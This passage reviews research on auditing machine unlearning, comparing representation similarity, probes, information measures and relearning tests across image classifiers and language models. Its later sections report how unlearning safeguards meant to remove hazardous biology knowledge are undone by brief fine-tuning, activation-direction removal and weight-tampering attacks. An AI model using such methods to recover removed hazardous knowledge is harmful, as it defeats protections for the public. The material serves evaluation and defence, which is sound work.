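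The numerator multiplies the two tables entry by entry and adds up the products. The score is 1 if the tables are identical apart from an overall scale, and close to 0 if they have little in common. Doubling every number in h(x) doesn't affect the score, but stretching some directions more than others changes it, even though that adds no information about the forget set.

The auditor needs activations from the unlearned network and from the retrained ones, so someone must have the training records to do the retraining. The next table gives average CKA with the ten retrained networks, a measure of direction explained below, and the probe scores from the same study.

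| Network | CKA, forget set | CKA, retain set | Direction, forget set | Direction, retain set | Linear probe, forget set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.580 | 0.916 | – | – | 98.20% |
| Held-out retrained | 0.800 | 0.926 | 0.956 | 0.543 | 45.14% |
| SCRUB | 0.517 | 0.819 | 0.925 | −0.280 | 46.02% |
| SSD | 0.603 | 0.897 | 0.884 | −0.336 | 70.24% |
| Amnesiac | 0.087 | 0.786 | 0.767 | 0.278 | 74.68% |
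| POUR-P | 0.627 | 0.915 | 0.816 | 0.401 | 83.38% |
| POUR-D | 0.630 | 0.891 | 0.849 | 0.064 | 70.24% |

The five unlearned networks label almost no aeroplanes correctly, so they all pass the usual output test. Their forget-set CKA scores, however, all fall well short of the null value of 0.800. The original network, which has had no unlearning applied, scores 0.580, higher than SCRUB and far higher than Amnesiac. Forget-set CKA therefore measures how closely a network resembles a retrained one, not how much it remembers. A network can score low because it has kept too much or because it has been damaged.

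The probe gives a very different ranking. SCRUB has a low CKA, but its probe score is within a point of the retrained network's. POUR-P has one of the highest CKA scores and the highest probe score of the five. The rankings differ partly because CKA subtracts the average representation first, so on the forget set it depends only on how aeroplanes differ from one another. The probe relies on how far aeroplanes lie, as a group, from ships and cars, which CKA on the forget set does not measure.

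CKA was also of little use in the first three blocks, where even the original model scored about 0.9. It separated the methods clearly only at the layer just before the head.

### The direction of change

Yong and colleagues also measured whether unlearning moves representations the same way as retraining does. For a set of photographs, let m_o, m_u and m_r be the average representations in the original, unlearned and retrained networks. The measure is the cosine of the angle between two shifts:

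cos(m_u − m_o, m_r − m_o)

The cosine equals 1 if the shifts point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Its null value is not 0, because both shifts start from the same point, m_o, which makes them partly agree whatever their endpoints are. If the three averages were unrelated vectors of equal length, at right angles to one another, the cosine would be 0.5. The held-out network's 0.543 on the retain set is close to this, so it is probable that retraining causes no strong shift in a particular direction there and that the networks differ mostly by chance.

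SCRUB and SSD have negative values on the retain set, well outside the range for retrained networks. SCRUB also moved the average retained representation 4.6 times as far as retraining did. This shows that SCRUB disturbed the classes it was supposed to leave alone, but it isn't evidence that SCRUB kept anything about aeroplanes.

To allow for chance, Yong and colleagues calibrated six scores against the ten retrained networks. Four are the CKA and direction scores on each set. The other two split the forget set's representations into the part that lies along the direction in which retraining moved them and the part at right angles to it, and compute CKA for each. The calibration has three steps:

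1. Draw retrained networks at random from the ten, with repeats allowed, and use the scores of all pairs to build a reference interval.
2. Repeat this 10,000 times and record how often the unlearned network falls outside the interval.
3. Report "detected" if it falls outside at least 95 per cent of the time, "no signature" if at most 5 per cent, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

The reference interval for forget-set CKA ran from 0.777 to 0.836. The held-out network showed no signature on five of the six scores and was inconclusive on the sixth, the direction of the forget set. Six of the seven unlearning methods were detected on every score. The seventh, POUR-P, was detected on four scores and was inconclusive on the two retain-set scores.

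This is good evidence that the unlearned networks differ from the retrained ones, but all the retrained networks used the same settings. Networks retrained for half as many passes, which Google's two-sample test wrongly flagged, might well fail the CKA audit too. A "detected" verdict may therefore mean only that the weights came from a different procedure. Yong and colleagues also warn that falling inside the interval doesn't certify complete forgetting.

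They also argue that the mismatch is concentrated along the direction in which retraining moved the forget set. The evidence is mixed. POUR-P and POUR-D matched retraining unusually badly along that direction compared with random directions and the directions between pairs of retrained networks. For SCRUB and SSD, the comparison with random directions gave little or no support.

### Relearning from five photographs

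A relearning test gave clearer results for two methods. Yong and colleagues trained the networks further on five photographs of aeroplanes and counted the passes needed to reach 90 per cent accuracy on new ones. Of the ten retrained networks, which serve as the baseline, seven reached 90 per cent, after 44 to 48 passes. By then, the accuracy of those seven on the other classes was between 36 and 58 per cent.

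SSD reached the threshold in all three runs, after 25 to 35 passes, and still classified about 80 per cent of the other photographs correctly. POUR-D reached it in two of three runs, after 15 or 16 passes, with similar accuracy on the other photographs. Networks treated with either method relearned aeroplanes faster than networks that had never trained on them, and lost less accuracy on the other classes. Each method had only three runs, but the ranges don't overlap.

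SCRUB took only 4 or 5 passes, but its accuracy on the other classes fell to zero. A network that labels every image an aeroplane would produce the same result, so the speed is weak evidence that SCRUB's network still remembered the class. Amnesiac never reached the threshold, although its CKA was the lowest of the four and a probe could still pick out most aeroplanes. On this evidence, a low CKA doesn't predict easy recovery.

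All these results concern whole classes. To check whether a model has unlearned Anna's photographs, an auditor would need a new set of retrained networks and a finer measure than the average shift of a class, as Yong and colleagues acknowledge.

### Scores for single records

Cosma and Finke (2026), in *RULER*, propose scores that start from single records. The first, M2, requires a retrained network. For each record x, the auditor computes the cosine similarity s(x) between its representation in the unlearned network and its representation in the retrained one. Then

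M2 = mean of s(x) over the forget set − median of s(x) over the retain set

The null value of M2 is zero. A negative M2 means the two networks agree less on the forget set than on the retain set, which Cosma and Finke interpret as residual memorisation.

In an example with invented similarities, three of Anna's photographs score 0.986, 0.988 and 0.990, with a mean of 0.988. Five retained photographs score 0.970, 0.991, 0.992, 0.993 and 0.994, with a median of 0.992. M2 is therefore −0.004.

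Cosma and Finke tested small networks on ten tabular datasets, such as income and heart-disease records. They removed 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the records with each of four methods, giving 12 conditions. On average, all four methods passed a membership inference test on outputs. M2 was negative in all 12 conditions, and significantly so in 10, in a statistical model that allows for differences between datasets. But the gaps were tiny, between −0.0008 and −0.0047. They say they have not shown an exploitable risk for a classifier that people can only query.

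The choice of the median matters more than the size of the gaps. In the invented example, the five retained similarities have a mean of 0.988, the same as the mean for Anna's photographs, so using the mean instead of the median would reduce M2 to zero. One retained photograph scores 0.970, which lowers the mean but not the median.

Cosma and Finke chose the median because real retain sets have a tail of poorly matched records like this one. If the forget set has the same kind of tail, its mean will fall below the retain set's median even after perfect unlearning. Cosma and Finke repeated the analysis with means on both sides, using a Wilcoxon test (which compares ranks) on the pooled results. The number of significant conditions fell from 12 to 3, and M2 changed sign in 5. Most of the reported signal therefore depends on comparing a mean with a median.

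They did check the null value by computing M2 for pairs of separately retrained networks, and the results were centred roughly on zero. However, those networks started from different random seeds, and their similarity averaged only 0.431. In the main experiments, the original and retrained networks shared a seed, and their similarity averaged 0.993. The check doesn't show that zero is the right null value when nearly all similarities are that close to 1.

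The shared seed is another limitation. Cosine similarity compares two networks' representations number by number, so it is meaningful only if each position represents the same thing in both. To achieve this, Cosma and Finke gave both networks the same seed and trained them on the whole dataset at every step. When they trained on small batches instead, as is normal for deep networks, M2 became positive for three of the four methods.

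### A score without a retrained network

M4 avoids the cost of retraining. The auditor needs only the unlearned network's activations and a list of which records are in the forget set. For each record, the auditor finds the most similar other record in the retain set and notes the similarity, n(x). Then

M4(x) = share of retained records x′ with n(x′) ≤ n(x)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five retained photographs have nearest-neighbour similarities of 0.80, 0.84, 0.88, 0.92 and 0.96. If one of Anna's photographs has a similarity of 0.93 to its nearest retained photograph, four of the five values are no larger, so M4 is 0.80. Cosma and Finke average M4 over the forget set and take 0.50 as the null value. They interpret higher values as residual memorisation and lower ones as a sign that unlearning pushed the records too far away.

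However, an original network should score about 0.50 on a randomly chosen forget set whatever it has memorised, because it trained on the forgotten and retained records alike. Cosma and Finke found values close to 0.50 for original networks on CIFAR-10 and several other datasets, and concluded that there was little or no detectable memorisation. But they would have found the same values if the networks had memorised every photograph equally. A retrained network, which was not trained on the forget set, may place it further from the training data, which would give a score below 0.50. In the experiments on tabular data, M4 was similar for retrained and unlearned networks.

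M4 was far from 0.50 in one experiment. Cosma and Finke trained a ResNet-18 to classify gender from 4,324 photographs of 158 people, then tested methods for unlearning all the photographs of selected people. With the smallest forget set, M4 was 0.94 before unlearning. It was 0.91 after gradient ascent, which trains the network to do worse on the forget set, 0.87 after fine-tuning, and 0.24 after SCRUB. Cosma and Finke take the high values as proof that the network had memorised identities.

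One reason to doubt this is that M4 should be low if the network grouped photographs by person. A retained photograph would usually have a close neighbour showing the same person, but a forgotten person has no photographs left in the retain set, so the nearest neighbours of their photographs would show other people. A score of 0.94 means that the forgotten people's photographs were unusually close to other people's, perhaps simply because they were easy to classify by gender. M4 for a network retrained without them would help settle the question, but the published results for this experiment don't include it.

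### Measuring information directly

Cosines depend on the coordinates that a network happens to use, and CKA depends on how it stretches them. Mutual information depends on neither. Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2026), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, use it to build an Information Difference Index. Let Z be the representation at some layer, and let Y be 1 if the photograph belongs to the forget set and 0 otherwise. The mutual information is

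I(Z; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y before seeing the representation Z, and H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the company removes one of ten equally large classes, H(Y) is 0.47 bits, so no representation can contain more than 0.47 bits of information about Y. Multiplying the representations by any invertible matrix does not change I(Z; Y).

Nobody can calculate I(Z; Y) exactly for a real network, so Jeon and colleagues estimate it. They train a small network f, which turns a representation into a vector, and two further vectors, g(0) and g(1), one for each value of Y. On a batch of K photographs, the training maximises

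L = average over k of log [ exp(f(z_k)·g(y_k)) / average over j of exp(f(z_k)·g(y_j)) ]

L is large if each representation fits its own label better than it fits the other labels in the batch. On average, L can't exceed the mutual information, so a good f and g give a lower-bound estimate of it. The auditor repeats this estimate at every layer of the unlearned network and of a retrained one, which requires access to both networks' activations.

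I(Z; Y) should be compared between the two networks, because it won't be zero in the retrained network either. If the difference at a layer is zero, then by this measure the unlearned network carries no more information about Y there than the retrained one.

Despite its definition, the index is closer to a powerful probe than to a count of everything the network holds, because its result depends on how well f can extract information. A layer that only rearranged the pixels of a photograph would lose no information, so its true I(Z; Y) would be as high in an untrained network as in a fully trained one. Retraining lowers the estimate because it makes the information harder for f to extract.

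Jeon and colleagues also ran a simpler test on CIFAR-10 with one forgotten class. They froze each network's feature extractor and trained a new head on a random 2 per cent of the training data. The network that had been retrained without the forgotten class then recognised at most 41 per cent of new photographs of that class, while the networks unlearned with random labelling, SalUn and Bad Teacher all recognised more than 82 per cent. The index rose and fell with the recovered accuracy.

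Gao and colleagues used the full training data for a similar test and found a gap of only about 15 points for random labelling and SalUn, because their retrained network scored 77 per cent. The amount of data is a likely reason for the smaller gap, though the two studies differ in other ways. A probe trained on thousands of labelled examples can learn to recognise a class from features that exist for other purposes, whereas one trained on about a hundred can do so only if the class already stands out. Auditors looking for residual information may therefore do better with a small probe set.

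### When parties share their representations

A company can usually keep its activations private, but not in vertical federated learning, where several organisations that hold different information about the same cases train one model together. Each runs its data through its own feature extractor and sends the resulting representation to the organisation that holds the labels and the model's head.

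Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?*, designed an audit called Mirage for this setting. In most of their experiments, two parties each hold half of every image. The main test trains a linear probe to separate the forgotten class from the rest and computes

gap = probe accuracy on the unlearned network − probe accuracy on the retrained network

On a set of chest X-rays that includes COVID-19 cases, a method called Boundary Unlearning cut the output accuracy on the forgotten class to zero. A probe of the network's internal representations still identified the class with 94.7 per cent accuracy, 15.4 points higher than on a network retrained without that class. A gap of zero would mean the probe did equally well on both networks.

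Boundary Unlearning also reduced the network's accuracy on the retained classes to 77.9 per cent, compared with 92.8 per cent after retraining. This damage doesn't explain the gap, because damage alone would hardly make a forgotten class easier to recognise. Training for longer didn't narrow the gap, which was 15.9 points after both one pass and twenty. Over the same period, retained accuracy fell from 89.3 to 68.2 per cent.

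Fine-tuning and SSD had slightly larger gaps on the X-rays, about 17 points. But both networks still labelled more than 90 per cent of the forgotten class correctly, so an ordinary output test would have detected the failure to unlearn.

Yu and colleagues call the linear probe a conservative estimate because a more flexible probe might recover more. That is true for each network's score, but not for the gap between the unlearned and retrained networks, because a more flexible probe may also recover more from the retrained network, as their comparison with a small neural network probe shows. The table gives Boundary Unlearning's gap in percentage points.

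| Dataset | Gap with linear probe | Gap with nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 X-rays | 16.6 | 11.8 |
| Brain tumour scans | 9.3 | 6.5 |
| ModelNet (3D objects) | 7.6 | 10.9 |
| Yahoo Answers (text) | 7.1 | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5.1 | 7.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.8 | 0.4 |

The gap almost disappears on CIFAR-10, because the nonlinear probe does better on the retrained network and slightly worse on the unlearned one. It remains substantial on the other five datasets. The evidence that information remains after Boundary Unlearning is therefore fairly strong overall, but an auditor who tried only one type of probe could easily misjudge the size of the gap.

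The gap also appeared in earlier layers. On the X-rays it was about 5 points after the network's first block, 11 after the second and 16 just before the head. CKA had shown little difference between methods at early layers on CIFAR-10, so a probe may be the better tool for those layers.

Mirage also includes CKA, but the results are harder to use. Yu and colleagues write that the unlearned networks stay closer to the original than to the retrained reference, but they tabulate only similarity to the original. On the X-rays, the retrained network is more similar to the original (0.981) than the Boundary Unlearning network is (0.957). They computed CKA on a random sample of all the data, most of which comes from retained classes, so the scores probably hide most of what happened to the forgotten class.

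To test the removal of individual records, Yu and colleagues removed a random 5 or 10 per cent of the training data and trained a probe to tell the removed records from the retained ones. Its accuracy was close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing for every unlearning method and for the retrained network. The retrained network had trained on the retained records but not the removed ones, and the probe still couldn't tell them apart, so it can't detect whether a network trained on Anna's photographs. Yu and colleagues draw the same conclusion and recommend membership inference or similar tools for single records.

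### Testing whether representations changed

In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) address a different concern, that a company might claim to have unlearned something and do nothing. They found that a provider can pass common output checks without changing the network internally. In their proposed test, Representation Unlearning Verification, the auditor runs the original and unlearned networks side by side and records their activations, without seeing the weights. The auditor needs the forget set, an equally large control group from the retain set and some reference photographs, but not a retrained network.

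For each photograph, the method measures four kinds of change between the two networks. Two of these measures use the Jaccard similarity, J(A, B), the number of members that sets A and B share divided by the total number of distinct members in A and B.

| Measure | What it compares | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Activation route shift | Which numbers in the representation are positive (P), and which are in the largest tenth (T) | ½[1 − J(P_o, P_u)] + ½[1 − J(T_o, T_u)] |
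| Representation shift | The direction of the whole representation | 1 − cos(h_o(x), h_u(x)) |
| Neighbourhood persistence gap | The ten nearest reference photographs (N) | 1 − J(N_o, N_u) |
| Manifold rank drop | How closely the photograph fits among reference photographs with the same label, as a percentile rank (r) | r_o − r_u |

For example, if six of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours stay the same, the two sets of neighbours share 6 of their 14 distinct members, so the neighbourhood persistence gap is 1 − 6/14, or about 0.57.

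Any further training changes representations, so a large change isn't enough to support the company's claim. For each of four measures, Zhou and colleagues subtract the control group's average change from the forget set's. When the company removes individual records, the control group has the same mix of classes as the forget set. They then shuffle the labels "forget" and "control" 1,000 times to see how large a difference chance would produce, and express each of the four differences in standard deviations from the shuffled average. The auditor accepts the claim if the second-largest of the four exceeds the values from about 95 per cent of the shuffles, so at least two measures have to agree.

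Unlike Google's three-sample test, this approach puts the burden of proof on the company, because the auditor rejects the claim unless the data contain evidence of a change specific to the forget set.

Zhou and colleagues tested their verification method on six ways of unlearning, including full retraining, SISA, SCRUB and SalUn, using two datasets of small images and one of faces. The method accepted 98.9 per cent of the runs that removed a class and 94.9 per cent of those that removed a random tenth of the records. When the company had only continued training on all the data, the method rejected 98.9 per cent of false class-level claims and 94.7 per cent of false record-level ones. It rejected 96.8 and 92.9 per cent when the company had trained further on the forget set with its correct labels, which strengthens what the network knows. Without the control group, overall accuracy fell to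 84.2 per cent for class-level claims and 77.4 per cent for record-level ones.

Unlike Mirage's probe, the method works on individual records, because it compares each photograph with its own earlier representation. It relied on the middle layers for this, and accuracy on record-level claims was 74.2 per cent when it used only the layer before the head. Anna's 200 photographs would give the auditor far fewer to average than the 5,000 in a tenth of CIFAR-10's records.

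But a changed representation can still contain the old information. Zhou and colleagues count their auditor as correct whenever it accepts a run of a recognised unlearning method, regardless of what information remains. On CIFAR-10, the auditor accepted 99.0 per cent of SalUn's class removals, although Gao and colleagues' probe had found evidence of residual information after SalUn. The 98.9 per cent therefore measures how accurately the auditor detects that someone ran an unlearning algorithm, and provides little evidence about whether the algorithm worked.

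Partial deletions expose the same weakness. Zhou and colleagues retrained networks on CIFAR-10 after removing only some of the requested photographs, then audited the whole request. When they removed a quarter of the photographs, the auditor accepted 6.8 per cent of class-level claims and 3.7 per cent of record-level ones. When they removed three quarters, leaving the rest in the training data, it accepted 84.2 and 64.7 per cent.

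## The view that forgotten knowledge must be hard to recover

It is hard to tell from probe scores and changes in activations whether information remains. Supporters of a fourth view instead ask how much data and computation someone needs to recover the forgotten knowledge, and whether a model that never had it would need just as much.

The difficulty of recovering forgotten knowledge matters most for language models whose weights are public or whose developers sell further training as a service. If a developer removes hazardous biology knowledge from a model and publishes the weights, the removal protects the public only as long as nobody can easily reverse it. The difficulty also matters for personal data, because the EDPB's test for anonymity covers all the means someone is reasonably likely to use.

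### A fair relearning test

Suppose a developer tries to remove the founding years of a thousand organisations from a language model. A tester then trains the model on all thousand facts and finds that it answers every question correctly. This result doesn't show whether the original knowledge survived, because the tester's training supplied the answers. A model that had never encountered the organisations would do the same after that training.

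Some researchers still run relearning tests without a retrained model for comparison, so they can't tell how much of the recovery is new learning. For example, *BLADE* (2026), which proposes an unlearning method for language models, trains unlearned models on TOFU's forget set and reports recovery for both its own method and a rival. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) does include a retrained model. Its method resisted relearning better than three older methods but less well than retraining, which suggests that some information remained.

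Comparing learning speeds like this is sound, but few people can afford to retrain a large language model. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed a cheaper design. They start with a question that nobody could answer by guessing, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the answer, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning process. The information is gone if the mutual information is zero:

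I(U(θ); Y) = 0

In other words, if the true answer had been 1949, the unlearned weights would not be predictably different. Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with a test:

1. Collect facts that nobody can infer from one another, and split them at random into two sets, T and V.
2. Unlearn both sets.
3. Train the unlearned model on T only.
4. Test it on V.

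Training on T can't teach the model the facts in V. If accuracy on V rises well above guessing after this training, the facts were still in the weights, and the training only undid whatever stopped the model from giving answers of this kind.

Deeb and Roger ran the test on Llama 3, an open-weight model with eight billion weights. One of their methods was RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which disturbs the model's activations on the text it should forget. The other two raised the model's error on the forget set or trained it on wrong answers. Three datasets covered knowledge from pretraining, the long first stage of a language model's training: the years of twentieth-century events, general exam questions and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. T had 628 questions and V had 157. They measured success as

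recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T / accuracy on V of the original model after training on T

The recovery rate was at least 88 per cent for every method on all three datasets, with the loss of accuracy on retained knowledge limited to 5 per cent. This slightly overstates the recovery because it includes correct guesses. For example, if the original model scores 80 per cent on four-option questions and the unlearned model scores 70.4 per cent after recovery, the rate is 88 per cent. Subtracting the 25 per cent expected from guessing from both scores lowers the rate to 83 per cent, so most of the knowledge is still recovered.

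Two further experiments show that the test can distinguish models that contain the facts from models that don't. Deeb and Roger invented people with random birthdays, took a model that had never seen those birthdays, and trained it on T. Its best score on V was 31.2 per cent, not far above guessing. They also taught the birthdays to the first half of a model's layers and then unlearned them only in the second half, so the model certainly still contained them. Unlearning lowered accuracy from 98 to 35 per cent, and training on T raised it back to 83 per cent.

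The twentieth-century events can't be compared this way, because nobody has a version of Llama 3 that was not trained on text about them. The result for those facts therefore depends on the facts being independent of each other.

When the model had learned the birthdays through brief additional training, two of the three methods did much better, with recovery rates below 35 per cent. The model also learns about TOFU's fictitious authors through additional training, so tests on TOFU may overstate how robust unlearning would be for knowledge from pretraining. Two years later, researchers still use Deeb and Roger's design. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), for example, evaluates new methods on the same kind of split.

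### Recovering hazardous knowledge

Another experiment from 2024 shows that a probe can miss knowledge that is still recoverable. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) studied a language model from which RMU had supposedly removed hazardous biology knowledge. Its accuracy on WMDP's biology questions had fallen from 64.4 to 29.9 per cent. Reading the answers directly from the activations at each layer gave at best 31.8 per cent, but brief training on five texts from the forget set brought accuracy back to 62.4 per cent.

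Five texts can't contain the answers to more than a thousand questions. Ten texts from the retain set worked almost as well, restoring accuracy to 61.6 per cent. Łucki and colleagues call these texts unrelated, but the retain set covers neighbouring subjects such as general biology. In a third experiment, they left the weights alone and removed certain directions from the activations while the model was running. Accuracy rose to 64.7 per cent, although the model had learned nothing new. They also used ordinary safety training to make the same original model refuse hazardous questions. The ten texts restored that model's accuracy to only 57.0 per cent, so RMU was easier to undo than refusal training.

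In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared eight unlearning methods on Llama 3, using five attacks that change only the prompt and six that change the activations or weights. The table shows the best model from each method, with its accuracy on WMDP's biology questions and a score for the quality of its longer answers.

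| Method | After unlearning | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Answer quality (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 78 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 13 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 68 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 71 |
| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% | 71 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 76 |
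| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 76 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 12 |
| PullBack & proJect | 31% | 32% | 64% | 78 |

Prompts recovered only two points after representation rerouting, which would have satisfied an auditor who used nothing else, but tampering recovered forty. The attacks that trained the model further took at most 16 steps. Only tamper attack resistance largely withstood them, and it damaged the model so badly that the model had trouble producing fluent text.

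Some of the training attacks used texts from the forget set, and there was no comparison model that lacked the knowledge, so part of the gain could be new learning. However, sixteen training steps allow little new learning.

Che and colleagues also argue that these attacks are useful for testing models whose weights stay private. Further training recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models they tested, and on 60 of the 65 when the UK AI Security Institute supplied prompt attacks that most of the team had not seen. A relearning test can therefore give a cautious estimate of what someone may later extract by prompting.

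*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) similarly reports that relearning raised accuracy by 27 percentage points in models unlearned with RMU and by 30 in those unlearned with a newer version of RMU, averaged over biology and cybersecurity. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) tested related methods and found that training on a few samples from one of these fields also restored knowledge of the other. This is strong evidence of suppression, because biology texts don't teach cybersecurity. Training on samples unrelated to either field restored nothing.

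*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that the best defences survive only several hundred steps of hostile training when outsiders test them. The developers of these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples.

### Forgetting and general damage

A model may also resist relearning because unlearning has ruined it. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) classifies forgetting by whether further training reverses it and whether it also damages retained knowledge. The ideal is irreversible forgetting without that damage.

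In one experiment, a language model with six billion weights was put through 100 deletion requests in a row, processed by gradient ascent, and then trained on the forget set again. The results depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Internal drift, in the last column, measures how far the activations had moved from the original model's before relearning.

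| Learning rate | Forget set: unlearned, then relearned | Retain set: unlearned, then relearned | Internal drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8%, then 80.8% | 14.4%, then 65.2% | 9.6 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1%, then 80.0% | 6.2%, then 65.0% | 11.5 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0%, then 2.1% | 0.0%, then 1.8% | 133.2 |

The original model scored 78.9 per cent on the forget set and 65.5 per cent on the retain set. All three unlearned models were practically useless, but two recovered completely. The drift had predicted which two would recover.

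Xu and colleagues trained the model on the same forget-set material they tested, so the forget-set scores don't prove that the forgotten material survived. The relearned scores are slightly higher than the original score, which suggests that the model learned something during the test. The retain-set scores are better evidence, because the model recovered its accuracy there without seeing any retained text. Most of that knowledge must therefore have survived the apparent collapse.

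One method, which changes only the most influential weights, seemed to come close to the ideal. It cut forget-set accuracy from 78.9 to 27.8 per cent, and training on unrelated text then raised this only to 31.5 per cent. In a similar run with retained text, accuracy rose from 37.8 to 46.9 per cent. But Xu and colleagues used weaker training data here than in their main experiments, so the easier test may explain part of the method's success. Retain-set accuracy also fell by 14 points in the first run and 10 in the second.

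*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* found the same problem in current methods. Models that had changed a great deal overall recovered little hazardous knowledge because their ordinary behaviour had already collapsed. Low recovery is therefore a good sign only if the model still behaves normally.

### Copying the answers of a clean model

The most direct evidence that matching outputs isn't enough is an experiment by Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a reference model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the reference's output probabilities on both languages until the two models' outputs nearly matched. They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to copy the reference in the same way.

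Next, they trained all three on Korean and tested them on held-out Korean text. The bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the reference learned it. The network that had started from random weights was about as slow as the reference.

The bilingual model had also trained on twice as much text as the reference, which might help it learn anything faster. But the extra training can't be the whole explanation, because the same thing happened in a second experiment where the forgotten skills were multiplication and division and both models had trained for the same number of steps. The two copies started from different weights but gave nearly the same answers, so their answers can't explain the difference either.

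This suggests distillation as a remedy, which means training a fresh network to copy the unlearned model's answers. In several cases, the copies relearned the forgotten knowledge about as slowly as a model that had never had it.

Distillation from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned weights only partly before repairing them:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + αβN

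N is random noise, β sets its scale and α determines how much of the old weights to discard. A larger α slows relearning but lengthens the repair. At its strongest, the method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and took 60 to 80 per cent as much computation. On WMDP, with a two-billion-weight model, it slowed relearning but lowered general knowledge scores by nearly 5 per cent, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think this is because their repair used a tiny fraction of the text used in the model's original training.

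This distillation procedure resembles the certified method of Koloskova and colleagues, which also shrinks the weights, adds noise and then repairs the model. But their method never uses the forget set after the start, whereas in distillation the new network learns from a model that trained on the forget set, and that model's answers can pass on information about it. If the company's unlearned classifier still labels Anna's dog in the cat costume a cat, a distilled copy may learn to do the same. Distillation therefore makes recovery harder but doesn't prove that the information was removed.

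### Models that never learned

Most tests on hazardous knowledge have no comparison model that never had that knowledge. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several such models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, after filtering texts about dangerous biology out of the training data. The stricter filter removed every document with at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. Filtering didn't noticeably reduce the models' general knowledge.

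The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant biology papers, more than ten times as much as models with conventional safeguards could withstand. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles had no effect on the filtered models' hazardous knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking (also called representation rerouting). The filtered models had similar general ability and recovered far more slowly, so general ability can't explain the fast recovery after circuit breaking.

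Newer comparisons also favour filtering. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) measured how much medical text an attacker needs to restore a model to the level of an unfiltered one. For a model with 1.8 billion weights, the attacker needed 1.5 times as much text after whole documents were filtered out as after RMU, and 13 times as much after individual tokens were removed. The advantage of filtering grew with model size.

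A developer has to filter data before training, so filtering can't help Anna, who asked for deletion afterwards. Filters also make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) notes that one filter caught 98 per cent of its targets, but only 44 per cent of the items it flagged were targets. It proposes confining the unwanted knowledge to chosen weights during training, so that the developer can delete them later. The deletion then also removes part of the effect of mislabelled examples.

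A model that never learned something may still be able to use it when the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues' models, trained on filtered data, answered well when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no defence they tested withstood further training combined with supplied passages. Making knowledge hard to recover from the weights therefore doesn't guarantee that the model can't help someone with the same task.

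### Restoring features without training

In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to recover a forgotten class without training the model further. They call the forgetting suppression if the class's representations survive in the middle layers and are hidden only in the final answer, and deletion if the representations are gone from every layer.

They use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the activations at a layer as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. For birds, they select the features that respond most specifically to photographs of birds. Then they run each photograph through the original and unlearned networks and change each selected feature j in the unlearned one:

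new value = h_unl[j] + α (h_orig[j] − h_unl[j])

Setting α = 1 would give each feature its original value, but Jang and colleagues use α = 10, which pushes each feature far beyond that value. The remaining layers then process these features. If the network now outputs "bird", Jang and colleagues conclude that unlearning had only suppressed the class.

The tests covered 12 methods, including retraining, on image networks pretrained on ImageNet. The table shows accuracy on the forgotten bird class of CIFAR-10 for some of the methods.

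| Method | Before restoration | Restored at layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from the pretrained network | 0.0% | 95.7% | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| Random labelling | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| SCRUB | 6.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| SalUn | 0.0% | 63.3% | 72.8% | 96.3% |
| UNSIR | 0.0% | 38.5% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| Bad Teacher | 9.5% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| EU-K, which resets layers | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

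Jang and colleagues conclude that most methods only suppress the forgotten knowledge, and that even retraining leaves behind features from pretraining. The second point is plausible, since ImageNet contains many birds, but it means that a high score is not evidence of residual information. The retrained network had no CIFAR-10 birds in its training data, yet it scored higher than SalUn and UNSIR at every layer. Pretraining also doesn't explain why the retrained network connects those features to the label "bird", which it never learned to use. The restoration itself may produce much of the effect, since it takes values from the original network and amplifies them.

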